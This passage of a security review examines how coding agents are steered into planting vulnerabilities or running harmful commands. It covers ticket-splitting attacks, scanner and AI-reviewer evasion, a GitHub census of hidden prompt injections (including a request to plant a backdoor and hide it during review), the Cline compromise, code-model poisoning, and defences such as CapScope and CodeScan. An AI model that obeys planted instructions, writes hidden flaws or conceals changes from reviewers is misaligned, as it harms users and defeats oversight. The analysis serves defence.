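Those studies introduced each flaw all at once. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies an attacker who splits a flaw across three tickets, the short requests for changes that a development team works through. The attacker could be a dishonest employee with permission to write tickets, or someone who has taken over a manager's account. A coding agent receives one ticket per session, and each looks like ordinary work. The application becomes vulnerable only when all three changes are in place.

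Steinberg and Gal built 199 sets of three tickets for 10 web applications, covering 31 types of weakness. They tested each finished application by attacking it. For four of the nine agents, they also put the whole change into a single request.

| Model behind the agent | Exploitable after three tickets | Vulnerable after a single request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.4% | Not tested |
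| Kimi K2.6 | 70.1% | Not tested |
| GLM-5 | 69.0% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 65.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | Not tested |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 1.9% |

The middle column leaves out applications that the agent broke. Across all runs with separate tickets, the agents refused only twice. When given the whole change at once, the Claude models usually refused and the GPT models usually wrote a safer version. An agent's caution is therefore a useful check when a single request reveals the flaw, but nearly useless when the flaw is spread over three tickets.

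Letting the agent remember the earlier tickets lowered the exploit rate by 2.0 points for GPT 5.4 and 22.6 points for GPT 5.3, with the two Claude models in between. Steinberg and Gal say memory closed about half of the gap between separate tickets and a single request, but their rates for these four agents imply that it closed only 4 to 35 percent.

People might not find the tickets suspicious either. Five outside programmers read the tickets from the 21 sets that AI reviewers had missed most often, and no more than one of the five objected to any given set.

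The exploit rates don't show how often such an attack would work on a project chosen at random, because Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate sets and kept those that worked reliably and read like normal requests. A real attacker would also select the most promising tickets, but might not have a copy of the application to practise on.

### Functional tests

Functional tests check whether a program does what its developers intended. They can detect a security flaw only if it changes something a test checks, and the portal's tests never use a hostile file name.

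An attacker has reason to plant flaws that leave the program working, because a broken program attracts attention. Yan and colleagues examined code in which their poisoned models had planted two kinds of flaw. Between 84.6 and 98.2 percent of the planted code worked, depending on the flaw and the disguise. Many of the failures were incomplete pieces of code, partly because the length of each suggestion was limited. In Steinberg and Gal's experiment, at most 13 of each agent's 199 applications failed to build or start, and none of those from the Claude and GPT agents did.

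### Static analysis

Some static analysis tools look for known dangerous patterns. Others trace outside input through the program and report when it reaches a sensitive operation without passing through a recognised safety check. The second method can find some missing checks, including the one on the upload page.

A missing permission check is harder for these tools to catch. The company decides whether an ordinary user should be able to open a particular page, and a general-purpose scanner has no rule for that.

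Steinberg and Gal provide the closest evidence on this difference. They ran Semgrep, a widely used scanner, with its standard public rules on all 199 applications after the three changes. It flagged 87 of them, or 44 percent. It missed 31 percent of flaws in which outside input reaches a sensitive operation, such as SQL injection and path traversal, and 64 percent of flaws in the application's logic, such as users gaining privileges they shouldn't have. It missed all 13 cases of a weak password reset or two operations in an unsafe order.

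Even these figures may overstate how well Semgrep did, because Steinberg and Gal counted any security warning as a detection. Some warnings could have concerned a different part of the code.

A capable attacker can also test planted code against scanners in advance. Yan and colleagues adjusted 15 kinds of flaw until three scanners missed them, then tried two other scanners. One of these, CodeQL, caught only about 6 percent of the versions on average. It missed 62 percent of the versions of one flaw, 82 percent of another, and 88 to 100 percent of the rest. An unusual scanner therefore gives a company only a little protection from an attacker who didn't prepare for it.

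### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can consider what a change is for, so in principle it can notice that an upload page never checks the file name. Munir and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small language model, as a reviewer of the vulnerable code that their insecure comments had produced. They compared it with two scanners: Bandit, which looks for known dangerous patterns in Python, and a tool that tracks outside input through the code.

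| Screen | Vulnerable outputs missed | Missed when the screen doesn't help define "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Tool that follows outside input | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| Phi-3 | 29.0% | 32.1% |
| All three together | 21.6% | 25.5% |

The strongest single screen therefore missed roughly a third. Phi-3 caught more than twice as much as the better scanner, but Munir and colleagues don't report how often any of the screens flagged safe code, which matters because a judge could catch every flaw by flagging everything. The study also used automated detectors, including these three, to label outputs as vulnerable. Any flaw that all of them missed was left out of the calculation, so the real miss rates could be higher.

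Steinberg and Gal avoided this problem because they knew from their attacks which applications were vulnerable. They gave 10 AI reviewers the combined diff from each set of three tickets and asked for a normal code review. The reviewers approved about 25 percent of the vulnerable changes on average, ranging from 9.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 38.2 percent for Grok 4.20 Reasoning. When the reviewers could search the whole project, the average fell to about 16 percent.

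They then told five reviewers to act as an attacker and try to write a working exploit.

| Reviewer | Approved after reading the diff | Approved with access to the whole project | Approved when told to attack the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

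Trying to attack the change probably helps reviewers find missing checks in particular. Each line may look correct, but a reviewer who asks what a stranger could do with the page has a reason to try a hostile file name. For Gemma, a small open-weight model, the new instructions made far more difference than access to the project, and that access made its reviews worse.

However, part of the improvement may come from how Steinberg and Gal chose the tickets. They used ordinary AI reviews when selecting the sets, which would favour flaws that ordinary reviews miss. A reviewer with different instructions could then look better even if those instructions were no better in general. An attacker who practised against the new instructions might also find flaws that the new reviewer misses.

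Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms only for Gemma with the attacker's instructions. It rejected 28 (4.6 percent) of 608 changes that eight well-known open-source projects had accepted in 2025. The rate ranged from zero in two projects to 12 percent in another. Steinberg and Gal treated all 608 changes as safe because the maintainers had accepted them and no problems had followed, so a few of the alarms could have been correct.

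A low false-alarm rate can still produce a lot of work. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 proposed changes contain a planted vulnerability. At Gemma's rates, the reviewer would catch about 9 of the 10 and reject about 460 others. Only around 2 percent of its alarms would concern a planted flaw, so developers may stop reading them closely.

Older models had far worse problems of this kind. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 harmless snippets that used a function for running text as code, and it called all of them vulnerable. It also flagged 13 of 20 snippets that decoded harmless text. Yet when the researchers disguised 30 real flaws to get past GPT-4, Llama 3 missed 29 of them and Gemini Advanced missed 25. These 2024 results show why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, though current models may do much better.

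### Security tests

A security test attacks the running program, for example by uploading a file with a malicious name, and checks only how the program behaves. It can therefore catch a vulnerability whether the responsible line is missing, wrong or well disguised.

Steinberg and Gal established which applications were vulnerable by attacking them. They repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed every one. But they had written each attack for a flaw they already knew about. A company has to guess which attacks to try, and a developer who forgot that file names can be dangerous is unlikely to test for that. AI systems that search whole code bases for flaws could suggest some of the missing tests.

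The timing of the tests matters too. Each of Steinberg and Gal's applications was still secure after the first two tickets. A company that tested security when it added a feature but didn't retest after later changes could have missed every one of these flaws.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss a third of planted vulnerabilities. Out of 900 vulnerabilities, the first reviewer misses 300. If the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second catches 200 of those 300 and misses 100, or one ninth of the total. If both reviewers miss exactly the same vulnerabilities, all 300 get through.

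In general, the share of flaws that passes both checks is

m₁ × m₂|₁,

where m₁ is the share that the first check misses and m₂|₁ is the share of those missed flaws that the second check also misses. Multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates gives the right answer only when the errors are independent.

In Munir and colleagues' results, 21.6 percent of the vulnerable outputs passed all three screens, Phi-3 and two scanners. If the screens' errors had been independent, 15.5 percent would have passed (0.786 × 0.679 × 0.290). If the scanners had caught nothing that Phi-3 missed, 29.0 percent would have passed. The errors therefore overlapped in part, and adding the scanners to Phi-3 helped about half as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

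AI reviewers from different companies might miss fewer of the same flaws. Steinberg and Gal report that OpenAI's models tended to miss flaws in logins and cookies, while Anthropic's tended to miss flaws that expose private data. They say that a pair with one model from each company caught all 199 vulnerable changes. If the errors of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 were independent, about nine changes should have passed both, so catching all 199 would mean that the two models miss the same changes much less often than chance would predict.

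But Steinberg and Gal also describe a vulnerable change that passed review by all four of their OpenAI and Anthropic models. The two statements can't both be true of the same reviews. It's plausible that different models make different mistakes, but a company shouldn't count on a pair of them to catch everything.

Different checks are also more likely to miss the same flaws when the attacker can practise against some of them, because an attacker who tries many versions of a flaw and keeps the ones that pass is selecting for errors that the checks share. Yan and colleagues prepared flaws against three scanners, and those flaws passed a fourth, CodeQL, about 94 percent of the time, even though CodeQL had rules for all 15 kinds.

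None of these studies tested human and AI reviewers on the same planted flaws, so it is unclear how often both would miss the same flaw. The two reviews may also not be independent, because a developer who sees that an AI reviewer has approved a change may read it less carefully and miss flaws that the AI missed.

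## What an attacker gains from each route

Even if a planted vulnerability gets past every check, the attacker gains nothing until a company releases the code and the attacker breaks into a system that runs it. An attacker who gets a coding agent to send out a key can use that key the same day. Speed is only one of the differences that would matter to an attacker choosing between the two.

| | Planted vulnerability | Direct execution |
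|---|---|---|
| Time to reward | Usually weeks or months, because the company has to release the code first | Seconds to hours after the agent reads the text |
| Control over the victim | Whatever the flaw allows on a system that runs the software | Whatever the agent's permissions allow, including a search for more keys |
| Number of victims | Potentially everyone who runs the flawed version where a stranger can reach it | Each machine whose agent runs the command, and many more if a stolen key lets the attacker publish software |
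| Traces | The flaw itself, and perhaps the text that steered the model | The planted text, the command in the agent's log and the network traffic |
| Deniability | High for a missing check, which looks like a mistake | Low, because honest mistakes rarely send keys to strangers |
| Use by rivals | Anyone who finds the flaw can exploit it | Anyone who sees the planted text can copy it, but a stolen key helps only those who have it |

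### Why most criminals would want the faster reward

According to the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, attackers who gain access through developers' tools work out what they can reach, then make money from it through stolen code, extortion, partnerships with ransomware gangs or cryptocurrency mining. Thoughtworks cites the security firm Wiz, which tracked a group called TeamPCP that had attacked several such tools, including the security scanner Trivy. In each case the attackers used the stolen credentials within hours.

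Criminals also tend to exploit software flaws quickly. In Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), John Hultquist of Google's threat intelligence group explains that an extortionist has to tell the victim about the break-in, so it is hard to keep using the same flaw. The extortionist's best option is therefore to attack many victims at once. An intelligence service that wants to read someone's files for years doesn't have this reason to hurry.

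The criminals in that case planned to exploit a flaw in a popular administration tool, and probably used an AI model to develop the attack. They didn't need to plant the flaw, because a developer had made a faulty assumption about whom to trust when writing the login code. A criminal who can find accidental flaws this way has less reason to spend months planting a new one. AI tools that search for flaws also make it more likely that a rival or the software's maker will find a planted flaw before the attacker uses it.

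### What attackers hide on GitHub

The best evidence of what attackers try comes from a census of GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026). Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for instructions that an AI agent receives but a human reader doesn't see. They covered every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, and part of GitHub's activity back to August 2025.

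Nearly all hidden text on GitHub is in HTML comments, which are part of a page's raw text but don't appear on the screen. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million items. They used language models to pick out possible instructions to agents, removed text that came from projects' own templates, and reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. Of these, 2,281 addressed AI agents, but most were harmless. Two thirds were notes that projects wrote to coordinate their own agents.

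Only 43 of the items were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million. Nakibly and Babo also replayed all 43 against five current models, using imitation tools to prevent any damage. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight of them.

| Attacker's goal | Attacks found | Attacks that GPT-5.6 Luna followed |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | 4 |
| Hijack the agent for a side job | 16 | 0 |
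| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 4 |

One of the attempted thefts used an issue in Google's Gemini CLI project that looked like a routine bug report. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy the project's access token to a place where it could leak. An attacker who wanted to change an agent's verdict might instead tell it that someone had already checked an issue and that it should let the issue through.

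A single account posted 11 of the 16 hijackings, all on one day and in its own repositories. Any agent that came to fix one of these issues was supposed to star the account's projects first. Without those 11, attempts to steal secrets make up 19 of the remaining 32 attacks, or about 59 percent.

In one hijacking, the attacker tried to make a coding agent write a backdoor. The target was a small game bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot's owner lets a coding agent build features that players request. A player requested a new command and, in a hidden part of the request, told the agent to make the command award that player a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. This is closer to malicious code than to a missing check, since the player would get the points without any further attack. The reward would also be very small, and the project has no stars.

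The attackers in this census mostly wanted an agent to act at once, but Nakibly and Babo searched the pages where attackers would naturally ask for that. At least 17 of the attacks were meant for triage agents, which sort and label new issues, often hold access tokens, and seldom write code. Someone who wants a coding model to leave out a security check would do better to put the text in source code or an instruction file, which the census didn't cover.

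Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, not criminals. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because the services can receive real secrets.

### How much the replay and the census can show

The four models that followed none of the attacks were three of Anthropic's 5.5 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items, so it didn't do the ordinary work on those items either. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, Luna no longer did anything the attackers wanted.

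An attack that succeeds 19 percent of the time on one model is still useful to an attacker who can post an issue for free. Companies tend to choose small, fast models like Luna for agents that have to read every new issue.

The replay was a poor test of whether a model would write the game bot's backdoor, because Nakibly and Babo recorded only the model's first response. A sensible coding agent would begin by reading the bot's existing code, and the replay would count that as not following the attack, even if the agent wrote the backdoor afterwards.

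The census has larger gaps. It counted only hidden text, so it left out visible instructions, and it did not cover commit messages, code or instruction files. It covered only public pages, while many companies keep their projects private. For comments, Nakibly and Babo had to rely on the partial archive, which in August 2026 held about 2 percent of the issues in their own collection. Their models may also have missed some attacks.

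This method would miss poisoned training data, which can consist of ordinary-looking code that contains no instructions. The 43 attacks are therefore a minimum count for one kind of steering, and they can't be used to estimate how often attackers try the other kinds.

The attackers don't seem to have worried much about leaving traces. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Only one targeted project had deleted the attack, and the account that had posted the 11 requests for stars made the other deletions. Where the author's account still existed, its median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. An old account makes a post look more trustworthy but doesn't reveal who is behind it. The posts also let rivals study and reuse the attacks.

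### How a stranger used a researcher's attack on Cline

A real attack on Cline, a popular coding agent, shows how quickly other people can adopt an attack method. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) found that text in an issue's title could make the project's triage agent run commands. An attacker could then tamper with files that the project's release system reused and steal the keys for publishing Cline. Anyone with a GitHub account could have done this between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026.

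Khan said in a statement in the AI Incident Database that he tested the attack on a copy of the project. A company blog post, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, reports that an unknown person found his demonstration and used it on Cline itself. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's developers removed the triage agent within about 30 minutes. They then cancelled the wrong key and didn't notice the error for two days. On 17 February someone used a stolen key to publish a tampered version of Cline.

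According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change in that version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the version was available for eight hours. It was downloaded about 4,000 times. OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, so the attack's reach is clearer than what the attacker gained.

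The attacker had posted several test issues by 31 January, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, so the whole operation took at least 17 days. That is slow for direct execution, but most of the time went into using the access. The attacker needed no reputation in the project. The test issues stayed visible in a public archive of GitHub activity, so others could reconstruct the dates.

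The attack would not have appeared among the 43 in the census, because the title of an issue is visible to everyone.

Direct execution can reach many people if the attacker gains control of something they all install. People extend their agents with "skills", which are reusable instructions. AIR, the company that found the Plugin4Shell flaw, reported that 925 skills in active use had been taken over from their original maintainers and together reached 134,000 agents, according to Help Net Security. An attacker's access can also outlast the session. Help Net Security reports that the tampered Claude Code extension tried to set itself to run whenever the computer restarted.

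### xz Utils and the patient attacker

The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux use, is the best-documented example of a patient attack on the software supply chain, though it involved no coding model. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack from public messages and code changes.

The "Jia Tan" account sent its first harmless change in October 2021. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby and had written about his poor health. Other accounts, which Cox thinks were probably fakes, complained that he was too slow and pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release.

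Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, about 28 months after the first change, and hid most of it in files presented as test samples. On some Linux systems, the altered library became part of SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely. The backdoor would let the attacker run any command on those systems without logging in.

The attacker, Jia Tan, almost lost the chance to use the backdoor. At the end of February, another developer proposed changing a different Linux component in a way that would have disconnected xz from SSH. The backdoor was also causing errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory, so Jia Tan had to publish a corrected version and invent an innocent explanation for the errors.

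Then a programmer named Andres Freund noticed that failed remote logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. On 29 March, about five weeks after the first release with the backdoor, he announced it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He noted that he wasn't a security researcher. The backdoor had reached development versions of Debian and a test version of Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, but few systems in everyday use. If it had gone unnoticed for another year, it could have given the attacker access to a very large number of servers.

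As far as anyone knows, whoever planted the XZ backdoor got no reward for more than two years of work. The work didn't lead to an arrest either. *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) says the attacker's name, Jia Tan, is probably an alias for one or more unknown people, although every message and code change was public.

A steered coding model could spare such an attacker much of this effort. Jia Tan spent most of the 28 months gaining Collin's trust, but an attacker who can influence a maintainer's assistant doesn't need the maintainer's trust. The attacker does give up control over the code. Jia Tan chose every line of the backdoor and could correct it when it caused errors, whereas someone who steers a model has to accept whatever flaw it writes.

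The attacker also has to choose between keeping rivals out and being able to deny intent. The xz backdoor responded only to someone with a particular secret key, so no other criminal could have used it. But nobody writes that kind of key check by accident, so once Freund had found it, there was no doubt that the code was deliberate. A missing file-name check looks like a mistake, but anyone who discovers it can exploit it.

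Jia Tan also seems to have planted a flaw that looked accidental. One of the account's changes contained a small typo in a test for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. The typo made the test always fail, so xz would never use the protection. Cox couldn't determine the purpose of the typo. If nobody had found anything else, people would probably have taken it for a mistake.

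### Why there is no confirmed case of a planted and exploited flaw

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker steering a coding model into writing a vulnerability that someone later exploited. The game-bot request in the census is a real attempt at something similar, but there is no sign that the agent followed it.

Some reports that sound like confirmed cases describe only warnings or demonstrations. OECD's *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a warning from researchers. SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* covers a demonstration by Pillar Security, in which Cursor and GitHub Copilot added an outside script to a web page and didn't mention it in their answers.

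A real case would be hard to recognise. Suppose someone breaks into a customer's server through the portal's upload page, seven months after the coding model left out the check. An investigator would first have to learn that a model wrote the page, which isn't apparent from the code. They would then have to find out what the model had read, but the company may have deleted the record of that session. The attacker's comment may also be gone, perhaps because someone tidied the file.

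Even with the comment and the session record, the investigator would have to show that the model wouldn't have made the same mistake without the comment. They would have to repeat the task many times with and without it, on a model that its maker may have withdrawn by then. The person who broke in may also have no connection to the person who wrote the comment.

The lack of a confirmed case is therefore consistent with two explanations. Attackers may not bother to plant vulnerabilities, because accidental ones are plentiful and making an agent run commands benefits them sooner. Alternatively, a few planted vulnerabilities may have worked, and the victims blamed careless programming. The first explanation seems more likely for ordinary criminals, given how they make their money. For intelligence services, there is hardly any evidence either way.

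### The odds for 1,000 assistants

Suppose an attacker plants the same text where 1,000 coding assistants at different companies will read it. In one version, the attacker asks the assistants to write a vulnerability into their code, and in the other, to run a command that steals credentials. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step.

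| Planted vulnerability | Remaining | Direct execution | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the flaw (0.3) | 300 | The agent tries to run the command (0.1) | 100 |
| The developer accepts the code (0.7) | 210 | Nothing blocks the command (0.3) | 30 |
| The company releases it where strangers can reach it (0.2) | 42 | The machine holds useful credentials (0.5) | 15 |
| The attacker finds it in time (0.1) | 4.2 | | |

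The attacker gets an average of 4.2 break-ins from the planted vulnerability and 15 thefts from direct execution, even though the models wrote the flaw three times as often as they ran the command. Better steering wouldn't change the order, because the attacker would get only 14 break-ins even if every model wrote the flaw.

The last step, finding the exposed flaws in time, matters more. An attacker who could find 36 percent of them, instead of 10 percent, would gain slightly more from the planted vulnerability than from the commands. An attacker might manage this because they know what to look for, but someone who posts text in public may not know which companies' assistants have read it. The planted vulnerability would also gain the attacker more if the companies blocked more than about 92 percent of the commands, instead of 70 percent.

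This comparison assumes that each company's code runs on one system and that every success is equally valuable. But a stolen cloud key could be worthless, or worth more than access to several servers.

### One flaw in a popular library

Suppose that one of the 1,000 assistants belongs to the maintainer of a library that runs on 50,000 systems. With the same invented probabilities, the chance that the model writes the flaw and the maintainer accepts it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent. If that happens, strangers can reach the flaw on 20 percent of the systems, or 10,000, and the attacker breaks into 10 percent of those in time, or 1,000. The average is therefore 210 break-ins from this one assistant, compared with 15 thefts from direct execution on all 1,000 assistants.

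For a library that runs on N systems, the average is

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 × N = 0.0042N,

which exceeds 15 once N is above about 3,600. Many libraries are far more popular than that.

Despite the average, the attacker has a 79 percent chance of getting nothing from the library. A gang that needs money this month might prefer the 15 thefts, while an intelligence service could plant flaws in several libraries and wait. Accidental flaws can go unnoticed for years, which suggests that planted ones could too. Log4j, a popular library for recording what a Java program does, contained a critical vulnerability from 2013 until a researcher reported it in 2021. The much more complicated xz backdoor was found after five weeks.

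An attacker could also use direct execution against the same maintainer to steal the key for publishing the library. If the useful credentials include that key, the chance of success is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent. The attacker could then publish a malicious version, which would do harm wherever it ran, so the attacker would not need to search for exposed systems. To match the average of 210 break-ins, the malicious version would have to reach 28 percent of the 50,000 systems before someone removed it. The tampered version of Cline was available for eight hours. Whether that is long enough depends mostly on how many systems install new versions automatically.

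## Which defences work against which risk

The same malicious comment or poisoned model can lead to vulnerable code or harmful commands, so a defence that keeps an attacker from influencing the model protects against both. Once an attacker has influenced the model, a company needs different defences for the commands the model runs and the code it writes.

| Defence | Against a planted vulnerability | Against direct execution |
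|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Little help, because the flawed file is the work the developer asked for | Strong, because a command reaches only what is inside the sandbox |
| Network limits | Some help, because the agent reads fewer outside pages | Strong against theft, weaker against deleted files |
| Approval prompts | Little help, because editing the file is an expected step | Some help, if the developer reads an accurate prompt |
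| Permissions set before the agent reads the project | Some help, because they limit which files an agent can change, but not what it writes there | Strong, because text in the project can't add permissions |
| Removing hidden text | Some help, because the model never reads the instruction | Some help, for the same reason |
| Reviewing instruction files as code | Some help, because a reviewer may reject bad advice | Some help, because a reviewer may reject a harmful command |
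| Probing a model for recurring flaws | Strong for the flaws the tester names | Little help, because the test examines only code |
| Tracing bad code to training files | Removes the cause, but only after someone reports the flaw | Untested |
| Security tests that attack the program | Strong for the attacks someone thinks to try | No help, because the command has already run |
| Records of what shaped each change | Help to find other affected code afterwards | Help to find the planted text and the stolen keys afterwards |
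| AI search of whole code bases | Some help, if a fix follows quickly | Little help, because it finds flaws and not past commands |

### Why a sandbox lets the flaw out

In the portal example, a sandbox can stop a command from reading the cloud storage key, and network limits can block connections to the attacker's server. But the agent needs to write to the project's folder to do its job, so neither defence stops it from saving the flawed upload page there, where the developer then merges it.

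Approval prompts have the same gap. If the agent asks to edit the upload page, the developer will say yes, having just requested one.

Network limits help a little against planted vulnerabilities, since an agent that can't search the web won't read a forum answer an attacker has prepared. But they don't always stop secrets from leaking. An agent that works on GitHub issues needs access to GitHub, and an attacker may be able to get a secret out through a public comment there. Keeping valuable keys away from the agent avoids this problem.

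Telling the model to be careful is easier but much weaker. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added security rules to the system prompts of coding agents running six models, and the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out fell from 67.4 to 43.6 percent. With the rules in place, the agents refused on average only 0.14 percent of 731 ordinary tasks on safety grounds. However, the harmful requests came directly from the user, so the test is only a rough guide to how well the rules would work against instructions planted in a project.

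### Permissions that a planted instruction cannot widen

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, an addition to the open-source coding agent Pi that enforces permissions outside the model. CapScope bases the agent's permissions on the developer's request, which the attacker didn't write, instead of trying to detect malicious text.

Before the agent opens any file, a separate call to a language model reads the request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and freezes it as the limit for the whole task. A comment or test result can still persuade the agent to ask for something else, but can't raise that limit. (An attacker might put an instruction in a file name, which Bouras and colleagues did not test.)

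Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a condition on its details, such as "the file is inside the source folder". A request to do e with details a goes through only if the agent holds a permission (e, φ) for which φ(a) is true.

The main agent hands parts of the job to sub-agents, each with its own permissions. It can narrow a permission when passing it on, but never widen it. Formally, it can pass on (e, φ′) only if the task's limit includes some (e, φ) such that φ′(a) implies φ(a) for every a. Because permissions are separate, the sub-agent that runs the tests can work without permission to edit source code. If a doctored test contains an instruction to replace a signing key, CapScope blocks the edit, even though another sub-agent has permission to edit the file containing the key.

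The researchers compared CapScope with three other arrangements on five small Python repairs, using the model Qwen3.5-Flash. They planted an instruction in one of five places and ran each combination three times. The instruction was to do something that could be legitimate in another task, such as running one of the project's own utilities.

| Permissions | Planted action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
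|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it covered familiar dangers, such as reading password files, and the planted actions weren't on it. It might work better against an attacker who tries to steal keys directly.

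CapScope's main drawback was that it made runs slower. Some of the delay came from the model repeatedly requesting an action that CapScope had blocked, a loop that a person watching could have stopped. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The difference in completed repairs is small enough to be chance, but two of CapScope's seven failures happened because the initial prediction left out a permission that the repair needed. This could be a bigger problem in larger jobs, where it is harder to predict which files will need changes.

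CapScope can't stop an agent from misusing a permission the agent already has. It also doesn't replace a sandbox, because the tests it allows may contain malicious code.

### Cleaning and reviewing what the model reads

A company can remove HTML comments and invisible characters before a model reads a page. This stops hidden instructions to plant a vulnerability as well as those to run a command, and in the GitHub census it stopped every attack that had worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. It also deletes harmless notes that projects include for their own agents. Showing the hidden text to a reviewer instead would keep those notes, but reviewing it takes time.

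The filter doesn't stop malicious instructions in visible text. The attack on Cline began with an issue title that anyone could read, and Bouras and colleagues planted their instructions in places such as README files and test output. The filter also doesn't protect against poisoned weights, because the trigger can be an ordinary licence notice or code layout.

Instruction files deserve particular attention. When all agents shared one policy in the CapScope experiment, the planted action ran in 11 of 15 attempts with the instruction in AGENTS.md, compared with 4 to 7 of 15 for each of the other places. All three attacks that got past CapScope also used AGENTS.md. Fifteen attempts per place is a small sample, but the result is plausible because agents expect to find instructions in this file.

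A project can therefore treat a change to an instruction file like a change to its login code. A second person would have to review the change with invisible characters displayed, ask why any rule removes a check or requires a command, and approve it. Files copied from templates should get the same review. The reviewer would probably notice an instruction to run a strange script, but may miss advice that sounds like good engineering, such as the Bochum researchers' argument that internal code should trust its input.

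### Probing a model for a planted habit

A company that downloads a coding model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can test the code the model writes. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a program that does this. The paper's first author, Shenao Yan, also helped invent the CodeBreaker attack.

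CodeScan can test a model for poisoning without knowing the trigger. If a poisoned model has learned to write a particular insecure passage, giving it the first token of that passage is often enough to make it write the rest. The tester doesn't know that token either, so CodeScan tries the tokens in a vocabulary one at a time. It adds each one to 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete securely, and collects the model's completions.

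CodeScan then compares the structure of the 20 answers line by line, ignoring differences such as variable names. If 14 answers share one structure and the next most common structure appears in 4, CodeScan treats the group of 14 as a recurring pattern, because it has more than 5 members and is at least twice the size of the next group. Much harmless code is repetitive too, so another model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether the pattern contains the vulnerability in question.

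The researchers tested 117 models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In the main experiment, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, but recovered the wrong code for three of them. It also flagged 2 of 27 clean models. A scan took about 58 minutes on average. CodeScan could find the insecure passage even when so little of the training data was poisoned that the attack seldom worked.

However, CodeScan requires the tester to name each type of vulnerability beforehand and supply suitable programs for it. The main test covered three types, all in Python. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 7.4 percent per type and the errors were independent, a company that checked for ten types would get at least one false alarm on about 54 percent of clean models (1 − 0.926¹⁰). In one model, CodeScan also missed one of three differently written versions of the same flaw, though that version rarely appeared even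 with the trigger.

The flaws in the main test are specific insecure lines of code, which are easier to recognise than a missing check. The researchers report that CodeScan also worked on path traversal, but an attack that only omits a line may not have a distinctive first token for CodeScan to find.

The choice of GPT-5 mini matters because CodeBreaker can hide vulnerabilities from older models. In 150 samples written to fool GPT-4, GPT-4 identified 12 percent of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5 mini identified 94.7 percent. All the samples were vulnerable, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

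### Tracing bad code to its training files

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, which is for a company that has fine-tuned a model and later learns that the model wrote a planted flaw. The company needs the fine-tuning data and an honest report containing the prompt and the bad code. The method also assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning.

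A language model first summarises the unsafe behaviour and picks out the responsible code, c. CodeTracer divides each training file d into pieces d₁, d₂ and so on, usually single functions, and gives the file the score

maxᵢ sim(c, dᵢ),

where sim measures how similar two pieces of code are. Using the highest score instead of the average keeps one bad function from getting lost in a long file. The language model then reads the 500 files with the highest scores and decides which show the same unsafe behaviour.

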